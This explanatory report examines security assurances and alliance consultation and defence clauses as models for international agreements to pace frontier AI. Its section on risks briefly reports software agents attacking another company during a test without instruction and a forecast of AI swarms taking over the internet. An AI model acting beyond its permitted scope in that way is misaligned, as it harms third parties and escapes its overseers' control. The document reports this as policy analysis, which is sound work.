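# Binding security assurances and consultation mechanisms in international AI safety agreements

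## What is a security assurance, and why would AI rivals want one?

A security assurance is a promise that one party makes to reduce another party's fear of being harmed or abandoned. States make such promises in alliance treaties, pledges not to attack, and agreements to consult when trouble starts. Researchers and, more recently, the heads of several AI companies have proposed that rivals slow the development of advanced AI together. A joint slowdown would depend on similar promises.

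In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He called this "pacing", a word that employees of AI companies also used in the title of their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Within days, the heads of three competitors backed him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* collected their replies. Any of these companies could in theory have slowed down immediately, but their proposals depend on the others joining in, as AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* pointed out. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did, but limits on the pace of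 progress would require the other companies in democratic countries to take part, and eventually China.

Anthropic did later slow down somewhat on its own. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company adopted a 14-day wait before putting a new model to work on building the next one, and delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would cover every leading company. The difference is at least a rough hint of how much further a company will go when its competitors must do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

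Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. A state that holds back alone may fall behind strategically, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). It may also gain little safety. If a careless rival builds a system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or one that escapes human control, the cautious state suffers the damage anyway.

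These worries concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building them takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND or other policy institutes, study AI work that uses thousands of chips over several months. Few organisations can assemble that many chips, so only a handful of parties would have to make promises.

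Those parties are states and companies. The main rivals among states are the United States and China, while the leading companies compete both within and across national borders. A government can order its domestic companies to slow down together, but no higher authority can order states to do the same. The two rivalries overlap, since an American promise to China about frontier AI would largely be a promise about what American companies will do.

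### Threats, assurances and guarantees

A threat is a warning that one party will harm another if the other does a particular thing. To work, it must come with a credible assurance that the harm won't follow otherwise. Suppose a government warns a rival that it will bomb the rival's largest data centre if a certain training run goes ahead. If the rival expects to be bombed either way, the threat gives it no reason to stop.

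Security assurances can be negative, meaning promises not to harm the receiver, or positive, meaning promises to help it. China gave both kinds in a letter to the United Nations in April 1995. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, and to seek help through the Security Council for any such state that came under nuclear attack.

In a race for AI, the leader could offer a negative assurance by promising to respect other states' independence however far ahead it gets. The lack of such a promise may itself be dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites war games about an AI race in which second-place states regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The games' designers expected a trailing state to feel justified in attacking because no treaty would protect its autonomy once the leader deployed its system.

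A security guarantee is stronger than other assurances because the giver commits itself to act if someone attacks the receiver. Before the First World War, the European great powers, including Britain, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. When German troops invaded Belgium in August 1914, Britain went to war.

Two kinds of treaty clause recur in this field. A consultation clause requires the parties to talk when a specified event occurs, but doesn't specify what they must do next. Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the 1949 agreement that founded NATO, the members consult whenever one of them believes its security is threatened. A collective-defence clause requires the parties to respond when someone attacks one of them. The best-known example is Article 5 of the same treaty, which treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all.

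### Binding and political promises

A promise is binding if it creates an obligation under international law or, for a company, under domestic law. A political promise creates expectations but no legal duty. In September 2026, for instance, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes as a voluntary, non-binding measure with no enforcement or verification. Looser still is an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary described it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found it in no written statement from the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

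A binding assurance is not necessarily enforced. If a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay, and officials can seize its assets if it refuses. Little of this enforcement exists between states. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only when the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to carry out its judgments. Prussia, the core of the later German Empire, signed a binding treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality, but Germany still invaded Belgium in 1914.

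AI policy has the same gap. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider a trusted third party that could inspect AI developers, report only whether they comply with the rules, and perhaps enforce them. They judge that it is extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with such authority. They propose building some of the checking into the chips.

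Legal form matters because a state that breaks a binding promise gives the other parties lawful grounds to respond and may find its next treaty harder to negotiate. But the state receiving a promise cares most about whether it is credible, meaning that the giver would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Ratification doesn't guarantee credibility, and a political promise can be credible without it if both sides benefit.

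### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

How much a promise can achieve depends on why each side would race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model for each of two possible reasons.

In the stag hunt, which goes back to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts. Either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so neither wants to leave while the other stays. But a hunter who suspects that his companion is about to leave will chase a hare himself, because otherwise he gets nothing. The hunt can settle with both men at their posts or with both chasing hares. Political scientists call this an assurance problem or a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint and abandons it only for fear that the other will.

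Researchers at RAND developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, and RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses it to introduce the AI race. The police hold two partners in crime, and each can keep silent or betray the other. If both keep silent, they get short sentences, and if both talk, they get long ones. But each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and serve more time than if both had kept silent.

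Two AI powers in a stag hunt would each stop if they were sure the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would carry on even then, because a lead is most valuable when the rival has stopped.

Good information can be enough for the hunters, because each will stay at his post if he can see that the other is still at his. Among states, gathering and judging such evidence is called verification. Verification alone does not help the prisoners, since a prisoner who knows that his partner will keep silent still does better by betraying him. A prisoner's dilemma therefore also needs enforcement, which makes betrayal less rewarding, for example through a penalty that a third party or the betrayed partner can impose.

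Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, is a trust dilemma. They use invented figures to show how fear can drive a state to build superintelligence even if it would rather not. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. An assurance that lowered its estimate of the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, provided that the government wants superintelligence only for protection.

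The disagreement is about that proviso. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the usual case for racing as the claim that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. This argument applies to the hunters as well as the prisoners, because it explains what to do about a rival who will not stop. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a state would keep building even if its rival had verifiably stopped, and the argument does not establish this.

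*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which either story can be true, depending mainly on how the harm from losing control compares with the advantage of winning. When leaders rate the harm high enough, they are in what the paper calls "Trust", where both prefer a joint pause but fear exploitation. When they rate it lower, they are in "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma and where both race, especially when they are nearly level. In a third case, "Subversion", the leader would pause but the trailing state would race to overtake it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The formal result does not depend on their sympathies, but the paper's view that a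 moratorium is becoming more plausible rests on a looser reading of polls, open letters and summits.

A column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, treats Amodei's plan as an example of the lopsided case. He wants the United States to slow down while export controls on chips keep China from catching up. A Chinese government could reasonably see that as an attempt to hold it back, accompanied by only a weak assurance.

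It is unclear whether the American and Chinese governments are both racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to promote the idea of such a race. But China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place, as War on the Rocks notes, and the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Neither fact proves that Beijing is racing for superintelligence as state policy. If Washington is misreading China, assurances would be more useful, because in a stag hunt one side's mistaken belief about the other is enough to prevent cooperation.

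### The risks behind the case for restraint

Advocates of joint restraint usually name three dangers. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what an AI system does, even when it acts against their intentions. Roussel and colleagues say this would harm both the developer and its rival, which gives enemies a common interest in preventing it. Amodei's example is a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone having asked them to. He concedes that the damage was minimal, but predicts that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

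Misuse covers criminals or terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Military instability has two sources in this literature. Armed forces may rush unreliable systems into service to keep up with a rival, and a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind may strike first. In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise concludes that such shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

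The size of these risks is disputed, even among people who design remedies for them. Petrie and colleagues call all of their examples speculative to various degrees, and Baker and colleagues describe the comparison with nuclear war as debated. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the rest put the chance lower.

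President Trump told an audience at the APEC summit in November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that call for care. He has also said that "whoever wins AI wins". Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the danger as they perceive it. On their model, a president with these views has little reason to accept restraint, even if he trusts a rival's promise to do the same.

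## What do consultation and collective-defence clauses oblige allies to do?

Consultation and collective-defence clauses vary in how much they oblige allies to do. The weakest require the parties only to talk. Stronger ones require each party to act but let it choose how, and the strongest require each to help with everything it has. Rivals drafting an AI agreement would have to choose from much the same wordings. That choice is difficult because the strongest alliances don't always have the strongest wording.

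The table compares six clauses. The wording of the NATO articles comes from NATO's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949). The others appear in *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026), a memorandum in which the Public International Law & Policy Group, a non-profit, and the law firm White & Case collected models for protecting Ukraine. ANZUS is the 1951 treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The US and 20 other countries in the Americas signed the Rio Treaty in 1947, and the European Union's clause took effect in 2009.

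| Clause | Trigger | Who decides that it applies | What must follow | What each party may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 4 | A threat to any member's territory, independence or security | Any one member | The members consult | Everything after the talks |
| ANZUS, Article III | The same kind of threat, in the Pacific | Any one party | The parties consult | Everything after the talks |
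| ANZUS, Article IV | An armed attack on a party in the Pacific area | The text names nobody, so each party judges | Each acts to meet the common danger | The kind and amount of action, within its constitutional processes |
| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 | An armed attack on a member in Europe or North America | The text names nobody; in practice, all members by consensus | Each assists the victim at once | The action it "deems necessary", including whether to use force |
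| Rio Treaty, Article 3 | An armed attack by any state on an American state | The victim asks for help, and the members' joint body then meets | Each assists, and the joint body agrees on collective measures | Its own first measures, and whether to use force |
| Treaty on European Union, Article 42(7) | Armed aggression on a member's territory | The text names nobody; in practice, the victim invokes it | The others aid it "by all the means in their power" | The kind of aid; neutral members keep their own defence policies |

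### How much each clause leaves open

A consultation clause is easy to trigger because it depends on one party's opinion. The threat need not be an attack, and under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty it can come from anywhere in the world. Eight eastern NATO members used the article in February 2022 when Russia invaded Ukraine, which is not a member. The Southeast Asia Collective Defense Treaty of 1954 had a slightly more demanding clause. Its parties had to consult immediately "in order to agree on the measures" for their common defence, but they were not obliged to reach agreement.

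ANZUS adds a duty to act but specifies little about what that duty requires. Australia sought a firmer American promise in 1963, when Indonesia was threatening the new country of Malaysia, where Australian troops were stationed. The US gave the Australian ambassador a written interpretation of the treaty. Under it, the US would decide on its response in consultation with the other parties, with options ranging from diplomacy to armed force "in an extreme situation".

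The Ukraine memorandum ranks ANZUS well below NATO's Article 5 because ANZUS does not treat an attack on one party as an attack on all, and because each party acts only "in accordance with its constitutional processes". The second reason is weak, since Article 11 of the North Atlantic Treaty also has members carry out all of its provisions through their constitutional processes. The US Congress therefore has as large a role under the North Atlantic Treaty as under ANZUS.

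The same lawyers call Article 5 "automatic" in their summary, but later in the memorandum they describe it as a commitment activated by a political decision, which each ally fulfils in its own way. The treaty supports the later description, and NATO accepts that assistance under Article 5 may or may not involve armed force. Article 5 does go further than ANZUS in promising to assist the victim, rather than to meet a danger, and to do so "forthwith".

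The minimum an ally could lawfully do under Article 5 is unclear. Rhetorical support alone would probably fall short, although CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says an ally could vote to invoke the article and then offer nothing more. The treaty requires action "to restore and maintain the security of the North Atlantic area", and a government that offered only words during an invasion would struggle to argue that it honestly thought nothing more was necessary. But no court is likely to hear that argument. The members have ratified a duty to assist, though the treaty leaves the amount of assistance open. *Explaining NATO's Article 4 as Estonia seeks consultations over Russian airspace violation*, an Associated Press explainer in The Independent, is therefore misleading when it calls Article 5 a political commitment and not a legal requirement.

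The Rio Treaty limits this freedom. Its members can decide by a two-thirds vote to break off diplomatic relations or trade with an aggressor, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. However, no member can be required to use armed force without its consent. In 1964 the members voted by 15 to 4 to cut diplomatic and trade ties with Cuba. Mexico refused and kept its embassy in Havana, and the other members did nothing to make it comply.

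The EU's clause has the most demanding wording of the six, but the text that follows weakens the promise by preserving the policies of neutral members and leaving NATO as the foundation of collective defence for the EU states that belong to it. The EU has no standing military command comparable to NATO's, so each government negotiates its help with the country attacked. France invoked the clause after terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015. Other governments then made their own offers of help, and Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to support the campaign against Islamic State.

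Six European states once tried to remove national discretion from collective defence. In 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have merged their forces into a common army with a common budget, so that an army belonging to all of them would have responded to an attack on any member. The treaty never took effect because the French parliament would not approve it. Governments have promised to defend one another many times since, but each still decides for itself whether to fight.

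### Article 4 in September 2025

Early on 10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and allied jets shot some down. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 the same day. It did not have to prove that Russia had sent the drones deliberately or that they amounted to an armed attack.

The request went to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, where all 32 members have a seat. Every member keeps a permanent delegation in Brussels, so the ambassadors could meet within hours. According to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*, governments in such a meeting may exchange information, tell the others what they have already decided to do, or seek a joint policy. A joint policy requires consensus, so a single objection can prevent it.

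Article 4 entitled Poland only to a meeting, but Poland also got a joint policy. Two days after its request, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation that strengthened the alliance's eastern flank with European aircraft and other defences.

Estonia got less from its request later that month. It reported that three Russian fighter jets had spent 12 minutes in its airspace on 19 September, which Russia denied. The Council met on 23 September, condemned the incursion and warned Russia, but launched no new operation.

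Results varied just as much before 2025. Turkey made five of the nine requests in NATO's list. In June 2012 it asked for a meeting after Syria shot down one of its jets, and soon said it would respond only through diplomacy. That October, after Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians, Turkey consulted its allies again and later asked for Patriot air-defence missiles, which they sent. In July 2015 it called a meeting after several terrorist attacks, partly to inform its allies of what it was already doing.

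### Article 5 in 2001

On 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, the Council agreed in a published decision that Article 5 would apply if the attack had come from abroad. The allies did not hold an Article 4 consultation first. American officials presented their evidence over the following weeks, and on 2 October NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, announced that it showed the attack had come from abroad.

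Two days later, the allies agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested. NATO said these would expand the options in the campaign against terrorism. The allies would share more intelligence, guard American facilities in their countries, and open their airspace, ports and airfields to military flights and ships. They would also replace some of the forces that the US needed elsewhere. From mid-October 2001 to mid-May 2002, seven NATO radar aircraft helped patrol American skies, in what NATO calls its first anti-terror operation.

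None of the eight measures obliged an ally to fight. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October under its own command, with Britain and later other partners it chose. Article 5 committed the allies to help the victim but gave them no vote on how it waged its war. Australia invoked ANZUS in the same week as the NATO decision, and it sent special forces to Afghanistan.

In 2001, the allies took almost three weeks to turn a conditional decision under Article 5 into a definite one. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center treat this as a sign that Article 5 can be slow, and warn that an attacker could use the delay to seize a limited objective. But the United States had no invading army to repel, and the allies had reason to wait for evidence about who was responsible. An attack by tanks would raise fewer questions than the 2001 attacks did, while a cyberattack or a suspected breach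 of an AI agreement could raise more.

NATO counts 2001 as the only time that it has invoked Article 5.

### What a duty to talk achieves

When a member invokes Article 4, every other government has to decide its position so that it can instruct its ambassador. An ally that would rather ignore the problem can no longer claim to be unaware of it. This may still be little comfort to a state that fears an attack, because Article 4 obliges its allies only to consult.

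Consultation also lets allies pool information. The member that called the meeting can present radar tracks or wreckage, and the others can compare them with their own intelligence. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a government raise a suspicion about a rival's data centre before it could prove a breach.

Finally, a formal meeting exposes an ally's silence or refusal. In early 2003 Turkey wanted protection in case the coming war in Iraq spilled over its border. France, Germany and Belgium were blocking NATO's plans because they thought preparing for the war would make it look inevitable. Turkey invoked Article 4 on 10 February, which turned a dispute over planning into a public question about whether NATO would defend a member. Six days later the allies settled the dispute in a committee on which France did not sit. They agreed on defensive measures and ran an operation to protect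 Turkey until early May.

The duty to consult has not always stopped allies from acting first. When NATO members adopted a resolution on political consultation in 1954, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, accepted it only "within the bounds of common sense". He said that in a sudden emergency, acting mattered more than discussing. Two years later, Britain and France attacked Egypt during the Suez crisis without telling the United States, while a NATO committee was finishing a report on how to improve consultation.

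Exposure can also make a government reluctant to request consultations. On 20 November 2026, three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, about 35 kilometres from an exercise by European troops preparing for a possible mission to Ukraine. Poland's prime minister called it a probable deliberate provocation. Poland did not invoke Article 4, although the incident was arguably more serious than the previous year's drones. A deputy defence minister said his government would raise it in the allies' regular consultations, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO discusses Russia's violation of Polish airspace*. The number of Article 4 requests therefore stayed at nine, the figure the Russian newspaper Kommersant gave on 22 November.

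Unnamed diplomats gave most of the explanations for Poland's restraint. Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4* summarises a Reuters report that some European governments hold back from invoking Article 4 because they are unsure how far the United States would support them. In a Telegraph commentary relayed by the Lithuanian site tv3.lt, Adrian Blomfield argued that formal talks might have exposed disagreement among the allies. The secretary general's office discouraged requests because it feared that frequent use would make the procedure meaningless, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur*, which cites the newsletter of that name.

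The Council met anyway on 23 November. Its members blamed Russia, and NATO's commander in Europe sent a radar aircraft to Poland. Poland also wanted to shoot down approaching missiles while they were still over Ukraine. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) quotes NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, telling reporters that "there is no consensus on this". On 2 December the alliance's foreign ministers failed to agree even on a strongly worded statement, according to a Politico report that the Estonian broadcaster ERR summarised.

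Poland could therefore get a meeting and some equipment without invoking Article 4. Invoking it would have put more pressure on the allies to respond, but would also have made their failure to agree more obvious. A consultation clause is most useful to governments that expect their partners' support, although these are the governments that need it least.

### How drafters choose a rung

Two recent treaties show Australia accepting different levels of obligation to different neighbours. In October 2025 it signed a mutual defence treaty with Papua New Guinea, known as the Pukpuk Treaty, whose central clause closely follows ANZUS. Each country recognises that an armed attack on the other in the Pacific would endanger its own peace and security, and promises to respond, following the procedures that its own constitution lays down.

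Australia's security treaty with Indonesia, announced in November 2025 and signed the following February, requires consultation rather than mutual defence. The two governments agreed to consult regularly and, if either country's security is threatened, to consult and consider measures they might take separately or together. Indonesia has long refused to join military alliances, so it was never likely to accept a duty to fight for Australia. The treaty largely revives a 1995 agreement, whose promise to consult did not stop Indonesia from cancelling it four years later in anger at Australia's role in East Timor.

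Ukraine wants a much stronger commitment than the assurances it received in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Those assurances promised little more than consultation if trouble arose. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine signed agreements with several partners that contain practical commitments, such as training and aircraft. The partners deliberately made them executive agreements rather than treaties, which made them quick to adopt but easier for a later government to abandon.

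The Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case drafted clauses that Ukraine could ask for. Their clause for a treaty with a single ally adapts America's treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, removing the reference to constitutional processes and adding the word "immediately". It covers only attacks in Europe, so that Ukraine would not have to join an ally's wars in the Middle East or Africa. A separate provision would let the ally's forces use Ukrainian bases, ports and airports.

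For a treaty with many allies, the lawyers combine the Rio Treaty with NATO's Article 5. An attack on Ukraine would count as an attack on all the parties, and each would "immediately assist" by taking "such action as it deems necessary". The parties would decide together when to stop. NATO's members must end their measures once the United Nations Security Council has done what is necessary to restore peace, but the lawyers did not want Ukraine's protection to depend on a body where Russia has a veto. For threats short of an armed attack, they also propose a consultation clause that lists measures for the parties to discuss, including troop deployments, intelligence and weapons.

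Even these lawyers, drafting for the country that needs the help, left each ally to judge what action is necessary. They call the duty to assist an "obligation of result", which normally means that a party must achieve a defined outcome. But if each ally also decides how much to do, it is difficult to see what outcome it would have to achieve. The word "immediately" limits how long an ally may wait but sets no minimum for what it must send.

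The diplomatic talks have moved towards similar language. In November 2026 Jared Kushner, President Trump's envoy and son-in-law, said that Trump was open to a guarantee for Ukraine modelled on Article 5. Under the conditions reported in Fakti.bg's *Kushner: Trump open to Article 5-style guarantees for Ukraine*, Congress would have to approve the guarantee, and the wider security arrangements would have to make it extremely unlikely that it would ever be needed. Kushner also wants permanent channels for consultation and crisis communication, so the plan would use consultation, the weakest obligation, to avoid testing a stronger one.

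The Russian position is unclear. *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Kushner claimed Moscow was "comfortable" with such a guarantee, but that a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine unacceptable. The Washington Post's sources say President Putin accepted the idea in private, provided American and European troops stay out of Ukraine. According to *Ginerele lui Trump confirmă*, a Romanian article relaying the Post's account, if Russia attacked again, NATO forces could enter quickly and the West would restore its sanctions.

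That condition would exclude the bases that the lawyers wanted alongside their clause. Blomfield suggests that Putin might tolerate an Article 5-style guarantee because he thinks NATO's own has become weak. This is speculation, but it explains why Ukraine cannot judge an offer by its wording alone. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump team's NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* reports that some European allies are hopeful about the American proposal but fear it will require concessions to Russia. On 23 November the Ukrainian government said it had not yet seen any commitment in writing, according to *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026).

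## What makes an alliance promise credible, and how often is it kept?

Most alliance treaties let each ally decide how much help to send, so a state that relies on such a treaty has to judge whether its ally will want to send any. Signing a treaty is much easier than fighting a war, and by the time an attack comes, a different government may be in office. Much of the theory of alliances is about what a state can do in advance so that it will still want to keep its promise.

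The credibility problem became acute in the 1950s, when the United States threatened to answer even minor aggression against its allies with nuclear war. Carrying out the threat would have invited Soviet nuclear retaliation, so Soviet leaders had reason to doubt it. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a government could tie its own hands by making it impossible or disastrous to back out. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces this idea through the Cold War, but it is much older than Schelling. In ancient Greece, during the Peloponnesian Wars, the two sides sometimes exchanged hostages when they made an agreement, and a side that broke its word could expect the other to kill the hostages it had given.

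### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways for a leader to show that a commitment is serious. A leader can tie his hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if he breaks his promise. A public pledge can do this because voters may punish a leader who abandons it, which Fearon calls an audience cost. A leader can also sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance to mobilise troops, that he can't recover whether or not an attack follows.

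A sunk cost is evidence that a government cares about its ally, since one that cared little would be unlikely to spend billions on bases there. But once it has built the bases, the money is gone, and the spending alone gives it no further reason to fight. Tying hands directly affects the later decision whether to fight by increasing the penalty for staying out.

Fearon built a simple mathematical model of each method. In both models, leaders never bluff by sending the signal and then failing to respond to a challenge. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. One advantage of tying hands is that the leader loses nothing if the promise deters the attacker, while a sunk cost is lost even then. But tying hands also raises the risk of war, because a leader who has staked his reputation will fight in some cases where he would otherwise have backed down.

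Governments do sometimes bluff, and Fearon called it a puzzle that his model's logic doesn't always hold. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a partial explanation. Mobilising troops costs money whether or not war follows, but it also improves the chance of winning a war, so it combines both kinds of signal. Bluffing becomes possible again once a model allows for this.

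Some evidence suggests that politicians read these signals as the theory predicts. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both kinds of signal affected how resolved the politicians thought a leader was, and members of the public reacted to them too.

James Morrow, another political scientist, asked why governments write alliances down, since states with common interests could help each other without a treaty. He suggested that a treaty may reveal that an ally already intends to help, or may create that intention by changing what the ally stands to gain or lose. A treaty can reveal intent only if signing has drawbacks, because otherwise an insincere state would sign just as readily. Changing an ally's intention requires an audience that will penalise a broken promise.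 A written text helps here because voters and other governments can compare it with what the leader does.

### A worked example

An ally helps if its stake in the victim's survival, plus what it would lose by breaking its word, exceeds what it would lose by fighting. Suppose the stake is worth 3 and the loss from fighting is 5, in whatever units the government uses to compare them. Without a promise, the ally stays out. If it has signed a treaty, it fights only if breaking it would cause a loss of reputation greater than 2. A loss of 1 brings the total to 4, so the ally still stays out, but a loss of 3 brings it to 6, so the ally fights.

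Ratification mainly increases the damage to a country's reputation if it breaks its promise. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president who later ignores it breaks a promise that many politicians from both parties have endorsed. The country's other allies will also wonder whether their own treaties are worth anything. The damage can be smaller if the treaty lets each party choose its own response, because an ally might send medical supplies and claim to have kept its promise. The reputational damage from refusing to fight might then be closer to 1 than to 3.

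Troops stationed on an ally's territory give the country that sent them more to lose, since an attack on the ally would probably kill some of them. The American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. Schelling thought it deterred one anyway, because the deaths of American soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out. Such a force, known as a tripwire, doesn't always work as the theory suggests. In October 1983 a bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen on a peacekeeping mission, and within months President Reagan withdrew the force.

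Joint command and planning reduce the cost of fighting. Forces that have trained together, under commanders who already have a plan, can respond faster and should lose fewer people than forces that first meet in a war. If preparation cut the cost in the example from 5 to 3.5, a reputational cost of 1 would be enough. Joint planning also involves some sunk costs, and an ally that pulled out would give its partners early warning.

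An attacker can also change the numbers. If it has nuclear weapons, the ally might lose 50 by fighting, and no plausible loss of reputation would be large enough to make fighting the better choice. The American threat of the 1950s had this problem. For a promise to deter, the attacker must also know roughly what the numbers are, because a promise the ally would keep does not prevent a war if the attacker expects the ally to break it.

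Reiter argues that the conditions the theory describes hardly exist. He writes that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they make flexible commitments that leave them a way out. The wording of most alliance treaties supports him. This is a good reason to reject the claim that alliances leave a leader no choice, but a weaker objection to the example's more modest claim that a treaty makes one of the choices less attractive.

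### How often allies keep their promises

Researchers measure reliability by listing past wars, finding the treaties that each war should have triggered, and checking what the allies did. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, traces how the results have changed since the 1980s. The newest estimate comes from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), while the most cited is still from *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000).

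| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | All alliances, judged by whether the ally joined the war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | All alliances, judged by whether the ally joined the war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Defence, offence and non-aggression pacts, judged by their own terms | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All types, judged by their own terms | 50% |
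| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Alliances that a war invoked | About two-thirds |

The two oldest studies reported low figures because they measured only whether an ally joined the war, which many treaties didn't require. Leeds and colleagues read the treaties and counted a promise as tested only when a war met its conditions. For example, the United States had limited its obligations under the Southeast Asia Collective Defense Treaty to communist aggression. When Pakistan, another member, fought India in 1971, the treaty didn't oblige the United States to help, although Storm thinks a separate agreement with Pakistan did.

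Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same method in 2018 but continued the count to 2003, and those extra decades account for most of the difference between their result and the earlier one. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 from then on. Her percentages imply that allies kept 36 of the earlier promises (61%) but only 6 of the later ones (14%). The later period can't explain the remaining gap between 61% and the earlier study's 74.5%. Part of that gap may exist because the 74.5% figure covers more than defence pacts. The studies may also have used different tests for whether an ally fought. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann required it to have sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle, but Storm could not establish the earlier study's threshold.

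Chiba, Johnson and Leeds find that alliances have been less reliable since the Second World War, especially those with many members. This drop rests on few independent cases, and they trace the low figure for the larger alliances to a small number of closely related ones. One unreliable alliance that gets into several wars, or one war that calls on many allies, can lower the average a great deal.

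The American record shows how odd the counting can be. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States kept none of its alliance promises after 1945. Storm checked the cases and found that it had faced only five real tests. Two came from a single war in 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador, both American allies. The United States couldn't have fought for one without fighting against the other, so it was bound to fail at least one test. A third was the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan's government. The US Navy escorted supply ships most of the way, and the United States gave Taiwan's air force new missiles. China never took the islands. The data record a broken promise because American forces did not join the fighting on the required scale, though the treaty obliged the United States only to "act to meet the common danger".

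### Why wars are a biased sample

Wartime compliance rates cover only the promises that failed to prevent a war. An attacker who expects a victim's allies to fight will often choose a victim with weaker allies instead. If attackers could predict perfectly what every ally would do and attacked only states whose allies would stay out, researchers would find a compliance rate of zero, even if every other alliance were completely reliable. A rate of 74.5% therefore suggests that many attackers either misjudged the allies or thought they could win anyway.

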